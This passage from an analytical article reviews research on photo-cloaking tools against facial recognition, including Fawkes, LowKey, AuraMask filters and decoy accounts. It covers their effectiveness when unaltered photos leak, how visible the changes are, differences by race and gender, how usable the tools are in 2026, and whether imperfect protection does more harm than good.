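Noise on a small part of a dataset can have a strong effect if it covers a whole category. Huang and colleagues protected all the bird photos in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine categories unchanged. The trained network mislabelled most clean test pictures of birds, and almost all of them when the protected photos shared one noise pattern. It recognised the other categories about as well as it would have without the noise, and it rarely mistook their pictures for birds. Cai and colleagues got the same result with FUSE, which cut accuracy on birds to nearly 0%.

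The noise worked for the 50 protected people in WebFace because each person is a category in a classifier that learns to identify people.

The protection depends on the category having almost no clean photos. In the random mixtures, every category still had some clean photos. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, about 1,000 of the 5,000 bird photos were clean, and overall accuracy was still 87%. A person has far fewer photos than that, so these results don't give a safe number for faces. They also don't apply to a gallery search.

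### One unaltered photo in the gallery

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the system returns Bob for Alice's new photo at (0,0) because his photos at (3,1) are closer to it than her cloaked photos at (8,0).

Suppose a friend posts one unaltered photo of Alice with her name, and the extractor places it at (1,0). It is only 1 away from the new photo, so the system correctly returns Alice. The search uses the closest photo, so the number of cloaked photos she has in the gallery makes no difference.

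One unaltered photo isn't always enough for the system to identify her. If it shows her in profile or in poor light, the extractor might place it at (5,0), and Bob would still be the closer match. But each additional unaltered photo makes a correct match more likely.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in tests with real faces that a single unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection rate, even when all the user's other photos were cloaked. They used curated photos of celebrities, which may make the trainer's task easier than ordinary snapshots would. However, their test with two versions of Fawkes showed that a badly cloaked photo can reduce protection as much as an unaltered one.

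Shan and colleagues measured how leaving some photos unaltered affects protection against a trained classifier. They used the FaceScrub dataset and gave the user and the trainer the same feature extractor. Cloaking every photo had given perfect protection in this set-up, but the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were unaltered. FaceScrub has roughly 100 photos per person, so 15% is about 15 photos.

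A few unaltered photos can weaken the protection less against a classifier than against a gallery search, because a classifier is fitted to all the photos with Alice's name together and a small minority may have little influence. Shan and colleagues describe three things a classifier might learn from a mixture of cloaked and unaltered photos. It could assign both the real and the cloaked region to Alice, assign her the space between them as well, or find other features that both kinds of photo share. Any of these could let it recognise her real face. The trainer can also search a gallery instead, which doesn't depend on what a classifier learns from the mixture.

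### Photos that the user doesn't control

Few people can cloak every photo of themselves. Shan and colleagues list friends, family, employers, news media and government websites as sources of unaltered photos. They advise users to remove tags and to invoke privacy laws to have pictures taken down or unlinked from their names.

Tags matter because a trainer needs to know whose face a photo shows. A clean photo tagged with Alice's name puts her real face in the gallery under the right label. An untagged photo does less harm, but Shan and colleagues warn that a third party might identify her by comparing friend lists. Clearview AI may not need a tag, because its results link to the original page, where a caption could give her name.

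A scraper that has both cloaked and clean photos of Alice can sometimes tell that she uses a cloaking tool. Shan and colleagues split each person's photos into two clusters by their vectors. For a cloaked user, the gap between the cluster centres was three standard deviations larger than the average for other people. Choosing a less distant target for the cloaks brought the gap to within one standard deviation of the average without reducing protection, but the scraper would still have the clean photos.

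Old photos are the hardest to protect. Clearview AI already had billions of them when Fawkes appeared in 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a trainer can restrict a gallery to photos posted before the first cloaking tools were released and match new photos against those. Even a cloak that worked against every future model would then fail. They conclude that cloaking came too late to protect most users.

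This objection is stronger than the argument that the trainer moves second, because it doesn't require anyone to break a cloak. It is weaker for people with no recognisable photos online from before 2020. Many young adults were children then, so old pictures their parents posted may not match their adult faces well. A clear 2019 photo of someone who was already an adult is probably still useful for recognising them.

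### Decoy accounts

Shan and colleagues suggest that users whose unaltered photos have leaked could post many more cloaked ones, to outnumber the originals in the trainer's collection. But a user with 15 unaltered photos online would need 85 cloaked ones just to keep the unaltered share at 15%, where protection is already poor. In a gallery search, the extra photos wouldn't help, because the unaltered ones would remain the closest matches.

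Their other proposal is a decoy account, which they call a Sybil account. It works as follows:

1. The user opens a second account under another name, with no visible link to the first.
2. They fill it with photos of somebody else, which can come from public sources, a friend or an image generator.
3. They add noise to each of these photos so that the extractor places it close to an unaltered photo of the user.
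4. They post the altered photos, and the trainer collects them under the second name.

A decoy account leaves a person's real photos under the right name but adds photos under a different name to the same region of feature space. Suppose Alice has an unaltered photo at (1,0), and her decoy account, under the name Carol, has a photo at (0.5,0). A new photo of Alice at (0,0) is closer to the decoy, so a gallery search returns Carol. If another unaltered photo of Alice lies at (0.2,0), the search returns Alice instead. Adding more decoys makes it more likely that one of them is closest.

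Shan and colleagues tested this with a trained classifier. They assumed that the user had posted some cloaked photos and that the trainer had obtained others without cloaks. With one decoy for each cloaked photo, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as the trainer had less than 31% of the user's photos without cloaks. Without decoys, they had found a rate of only 39% at half that share. Using two decoys per cloaked photo raised the rate by another 5.5%.

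The test assumed that the user knows the trainer's extractor. When Shan and colleagues computed decoys to work on four possible extractors at once, protection averaged over the four stayed above 65%, again with less than 31% of the originals leaked. The trainer still used one of those four extractors. They also assumed that the trainer would collect photos from both accounts but would find it impractical to link the accounts across a large population.

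A person checking the results could undo much of the decoy's benefit. If the police ask for the ten closest matches, the list may contain both Carol and Alice, and the checker could rule out Carol because she looks different from the person they want. The decoy would then only push Alice a few places down the list.

Users can also post decoys for one another, as Evtimov and others have proposed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that no such scheme helps people whose unaltered photos are already online, because a gallery limited to early photos contains no decoys. Someone without usable early photos could still benefit, because the trainer would have to rely on later photos and might collect the decoys with them.

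## What using the tools costs and gives the person who posts

Most people choose photos in which they look good, so altering those photos to protect them works against the reason for posting. The tools also add work before each upload. In return, users get protection, but they usually can't check whether it works.

### How visible the changes are

A noise budget such as 8/255 limits only the largest change to any pixel value. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, also measured the total size of the noise, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives both measures for an average CIFAR-10 photo, with the largest change converted to brightness levels.

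| Noise | Largest change | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | About 8 levels | 1.49 |
| Autoregressive | About 23 levels | 0.99 |
| One-pixel shortcut | About 173 levels | 1.07 |
| CUDA | About 138 levels | 6.63 |

People can spot the one-pixel shortcut, although its total size is smaller than that of error-minimising noise. Autoregressive noise has the smallest total size but changes some pixels by well over 8 levels. Neither the total size nor the largest change to a single pixel is a reliable guide to what people will notice.

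CUDA gives every photo in a category the same plainly visible blur, but a scraper can still counter it. A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred photos was 23.3% accurate, but accuracy rose to 78.5% when Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened the photos by random amounts and removed the finest detail.

DSSIM, which Fawkes uses, matches human vision more closely. But it combines the whole picture into one score, so a smudge on the nose can barely affect the score if the rest of the photo is unchanged. LPIPS and similar measures can also fail to reflect what bothers people. When Lagogiannis and colleagues compared LowKey, Fawkes and their own filters, LowKey changed the photos least by the standard measures, yet viewers rated its pictures among the least acceptable.

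Reviewers could see the cloaks that Shan and colleagues called imperceptible. PetaPixel's *This ‘Cloaking’ Algorithm Breaks Facial Recognition by Making Tiny Edits* (2020) found the differences noticeable on a close look and compared them to dodging and burning, a darkroom technique for lightening and darkening parts of a print. Stronger settings can leave bluish spots or odd indentations in the face. Biometric Update's *Webtool changes headshots just enough to trick face biometrics scrapers* compared LowKey's effect to "sub-par digital aging".

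These judgements depend partly on how people view the photos. A reviewer compares the original and the cloaked copy side by side, while a friend sees only the copy. The user, who decides whether to post, has also seen both.

Fainter noise would look better but protect less. Shan and colleagues found that cloaks could reach 100% protection even against a very robust recogniser once the distortion (DSSIM) exceeded 0.01, above their usual limit of 0.007.

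The software that people downloaded did not go that far. *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* (Janssen and Carton, 2021) reports that the strongest setting in version 0.3.1 had a limit of 0.008 and took at most 500 optimisation steps, half as many as in the original experiments.

### Differences by race and gender

The balance between protection and distortion may differ between groups of people. In *Who Wore It Best?* (2024), Merino and King applied Fawkes to about 127,000 American mugshots of Black and white men and women. They used the open recogniser ArcFace and an unnamed commercial one to compare each cloaked photo with unaltered photos of the same person.

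Their main measure of protection is d-prime, the drop in the average similarity score divided by the typical spread of the scores. If pairs of unaltered photos score 0.80 on average with a spread of 0.05, and cloaking lowers the average to 0.65 without changing the spread, d-prime is 3.

The table shows results from two of the three formulas used to measure distortion. VIF compares fine detail and structure, while PieApp predicts which of two pictures people would prefer. Higher numbers mean more distortion. All figures are for Fawkes's strongest setting.

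| Group | Protection, ArcFace | Protection, commercial recogniser | Distortion, VIF | Distortion, PieApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 3.13 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.336 |
| Black women | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.205 | 0.297 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 0.344 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.331 |

Black men gained the most protection against both recognisers at every setting. Merino and King also concluded that Black people as a group got more protection per unit of distortion.

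This second conclusion is less certain because the ranking changes with the formulas, and white women came first in 7 of the 18 comparisons on each recogniser. One of the figures behind it also looks doubtful, because d-prime on ArcFace rose only from 1.01 to 1.12 for white women between the low and medium settings, while a second measure of the same shift more than doubled.

The choice of recogniser affected how much scores fell far more than race or gender did. On the commercial recogniser, the average score fell by less than the spread of scores for every group, which means many cloaked photos must have scored about as high as unaltered ones. A larger fall doesn't necessarily make a person harder to find, because the scores may still be above the match threshold. The mugshots were evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike most photos on social media.

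### Filters that people are meant to see

Lagogiannis and colleagues stopped trying to hide the changes. People already put filters on their photos, so their system, AuraMask, builds the protection into something that looks like an Instagram filter. It trains a network g to turn a photo x into a filtered photo g(x) by minimising

|cos(f(x), f(g(x)))| + A(g(x), x̃)

where f is a face recogniser's feature extractor and x̃ is the same photo with the ordinary Instagram filter. The first term is zero when the vectors of the original and the filtered photo are at right angles. LowKey pushes the vectors as far apart as it can, but most recognisers reject a match well before that, and the extra push can add needless distortion. The second term, A, is small when the result looks like the ordinary filter.

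The researchers trained two versions of each of 40 filters, one against ArcFace alone and the other against both ArcFace and a second recogniser, VGGFace2. They tested whether a recogniser would match an altered photo to its own original, which is the hardest case for a protective tool. The table gives the share of photos that each recogniser still matched. "Moon" is a black-and-white filter.

| Tool | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
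|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Moon, trained against ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, trained against both | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The version trained against both ArcFace and VGGFace2 did very well. The version trained against ArcFace alone gave almost no protection against VGGFace2 and little against FaceNet, which neither version was trained against.

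The user study had 630 participants across two rounds. Each saw one original photo beside an altered or unaltered copy and responded to eight statements about how acceptable the copy was. The Moon filter scored significantly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds. The other three filters had less consistent results. In the second round, which used only clear, well-lit faces, all three scored higher than Fawkes, but none scored significantly higher than LowKey.

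The participants also chose up to three tools, out of 14, that they would feel comfortable using on their own photos. Moon was again the favourite, and most AuraMask filters ranked above Fawkes and LowKey, though two ranked below both. So people can prefer a visible change to a faint one, but it depends on the filter.

Participants rated only the versions trained against ArcFace, which is a serious gap in the study. Lagogiannis and colleagues left out the stronger versions because they expected people to dislike the altered noses or the ghostly shapes around the person. Their conclusion credits Moon with both the best ratings and the best protection, but the ratings came from one network and the protection from another. They have not yet shown that a single filter can both look attractive and protect against recognisers it was not trained against.

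The participants also judged photos of strangers, and people may be stricter about their own faces. Lagogiannis and colleagues used strangers' photos because Fawkes or LowKey can take up to 15 minutes to run, and because asking for personal photos might have driven away the people who care most about privacy.

### What people can run in 2026

Fawkes is still available as a free program for Windows, Mac and Linux, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). BGR dates the last update to May 2022, but the code record shows a change as late as August 2023. A complaint posted on GitHub's *Issues* page for Fawkes in October 2023 says the program would not start on a then-current version of macOS. Fawkes has no phone version, so users have to move each photo to a computer and cloak it before posting. The program works offline, which Đuđić (2026), in *This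 Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition*, counts as an advantage because the unprotected photos never leave the user's computer.

Shan and colleagues estimate in their instructions that cloaking a photo takes about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an album of 100 photos would take about 100 minutes. At the same speed, a platform that wanted to cloak a million uploads a day would need about 700 processors running continuously, though graphics cards would be much faster.

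LowKey is a web service, so its users have to send their unprotected photos to a server. According to its University of Maryland page, processing takes about 30 seconds per photo, and the service deletes photos and email addresses afterwards. Users have to trust that it does. The page is undated, so it is not evidence that anybody still maintains the service.

AuraMask takes only one to three seconds per photo, because the slow computation happens during training. Lagogiannis and colleagues have published the code and the trained networks, but using them takes some programming skill. They also note that the developers of many newer cloaks have not released their code, so the older tools are the easiest to get, though no longer the strongest.

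Noise that spoils classifier training is even further from everyday use. The August 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 33 such methods, excluding those aimed at image generators. It records no evidence of deployment for 17 and an evaluation outside the developers' own systems for only one. Most process whole labelled datasets, and no app seems to offer them to people who just want to post a photo.

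Independent tests of the available tools on commercial services are few and mostly old. In January 2021, Janssen and Carton repeated part of the original Fawkes study on Microsoft's Azure Face. They used 101 photos of one of themselves, cloaked 70 with version 0.3.1, and trained the service on these and photos of 40 other people. It then identified the person in all 31 remaining photos at every cloaking level, although the strongest cloaks lowered its average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3%.

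Like the original study, this test used only one face, but it is still clear evidence against the claim of 100% protection on that service. Microsoft may have changed its system in the meantime. BGR reports that the Fawkes developers saw signs in early 2021 that Azure had been trained to resist their cloaks, and that they updated the program in response.

Janssen and Carton's result therefore doesn't apply to version 1.0, which came out that April. But later results give little reason for confidence. In the 2025 study that proposed synthetic faces, Amazon's service and Face++ still matched most of the cloaked photos.

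Users have no good way to check whether the protection works. The Fawkes instructions, as recorded in March 2025, still list a script for testing it as forthcoming. BGR suggests uploading the original and the cloaked photo to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This would reveal little about a gallery search, which uses a different model and different photos of the user. It would also give the unprotected photo to another company.

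### Who gains from imperfect protection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that weak protection can be worse than none. Some careful people who would never have put their photos online now do so because they believe a cloak will protect them. If the cloak fails, they are easier to find than they would have been without the tool.

Whether a tool does more harm than good in this way depends on how many of its users would have posted nothing without it. Suppose their share is s, the tool hides a share r of its users from a face search, and the search finds everyone who posts unaltered photos. The tool then hides a share r(1 − s) of its users who would otherwise have been found, and exposes a share s(1 − r) who would otherwise have stayed hidden. It hides more people than it exposes whenever r is greater than s.

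In Cherepanova and colleagues' test on Amazon's service, Fawkes kept the user from ranking first in 22.5% of searches. If Fawkes hid the same share of 100 users, and 10 of them would have posted nothing without it, it would hide about 20 of the 90 who would have posted anyway and expose about 8 of the other 10. If more than 22.5% of the users had posted only because of Fawkes, it would expose more people than it hid. A better recogniser identifies more users from photos that are already online, so a tool that helps at first can do net harm later.

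This calculation treats all users alike, which is its main weakness. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has far more to lose than someone who dislikes being in a database, and people in danger are probably more likely to have kept their photos private. A tool could therefore do more harm than good even if it hides more people than it exposes.

Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that false confidence is a real risk, but they reject the standard behind the criticism. Ordinary people can't match the resources of a government or a large company, so they should not expect guarantees. The researchers see protective filters as a form of resistance with four more modest aims:

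- Cover: a camera photo of an activist is less likely to match the filtered pictures on their pseudonymous account.
- Time: an analyst has to work on individual cases, which slows down mass surveillance.
- Deniability: the activist can say that they simply like the filter.
- Protest: widespread use shows how many people object to surveillance, which could support legal action.

The argument about time is the most doubtful, because a trainer doesn't need an analyst for each person if one retrained extractor can recognise everyone who uses the same tool, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' extractor did for Fawkes and LowKey. Deniability may work when a person asks questions, but software can detect cloaked photos very accurately when it has samples from the tool. Lagogiannis and colleagues don't report whether the software could tell an AuraMask filter from the Instagram filter it imitates. Cover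 and protest depend less on defeating a determined trainer.

They also set the condition that users must be adequately informed about the tool's limits and must combine the tool with other precautions. Fawkes's users were poorly informed about its limits. Its developers announced it as "100% effective" against leading recognisers, and the program does not show users which services their photos can still fool.

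Fawkes's developers hoped to do more than protect individuals. One of them, Ben Zhao, said the aim was "to make Clearview go away", according to Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020). Cloaks on millions of photos were supposed to make scraped collections unreliable and so raise the cost of using them.

People had downloaded Fawkes about 840,000 times by May 2022. If every download had led to 100 cloaked photos in Clearview AI's gallery, those 84 million photos would make up roughly 0.1% of the 70 billion the company is now said to hold. They would also mostly disrupt searches for the people who used the tool, leaving the rest of the gallery as useful as before.

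Zhang and colleagues give a better reason to keep developing these tools. They expect the gap between human and machine perception to last as long as developers train models with gradient-based methods, so people should be able to protect future photos with new noise.

They also want researchers to stop promising complete prevention and to measure protection partly by how much extra work it makes for the trainer. That standard is sensible, but few studies provide the figures, since most methods have been tested only against trainers who adapt little or not at all. When researchers have tested methods against informed trainers, the extra work was often small, as with Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' retrained extractor.

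A user may also want to protect the same photo in several ways, for instance against face recognition, training and image generators. Zhang and colleagues point out that almost nothing is known about how these protections interfere with one another or how to divide a single noise budget between them. Hiding the face also does not protect the rest of the picture. Đuđić mentions tattoos, clothes and locations, any of which can identify a person even when a recogniser fails to match their face.

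Critics and defenders both make assumptions about how users behave, with little evidence. Download figures show that many people were curious about Fawkes, but not how many cloaked their photos regularly. Lagogiannis and colleagues write that few people do, and blame visible changes that conflict with how people want to look. The extra effort and doubts about whether the cloaks work could matter just as much.

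If few people use the tools regularly, that would limit both the harm that critics fear and the benefits that defenders hope for. No study seems to have measured whether people post more photos of themselves after they start using a cloaking tool. Researchers could test this by offering a tool to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing how many photos of themselves each half posts over the following months.
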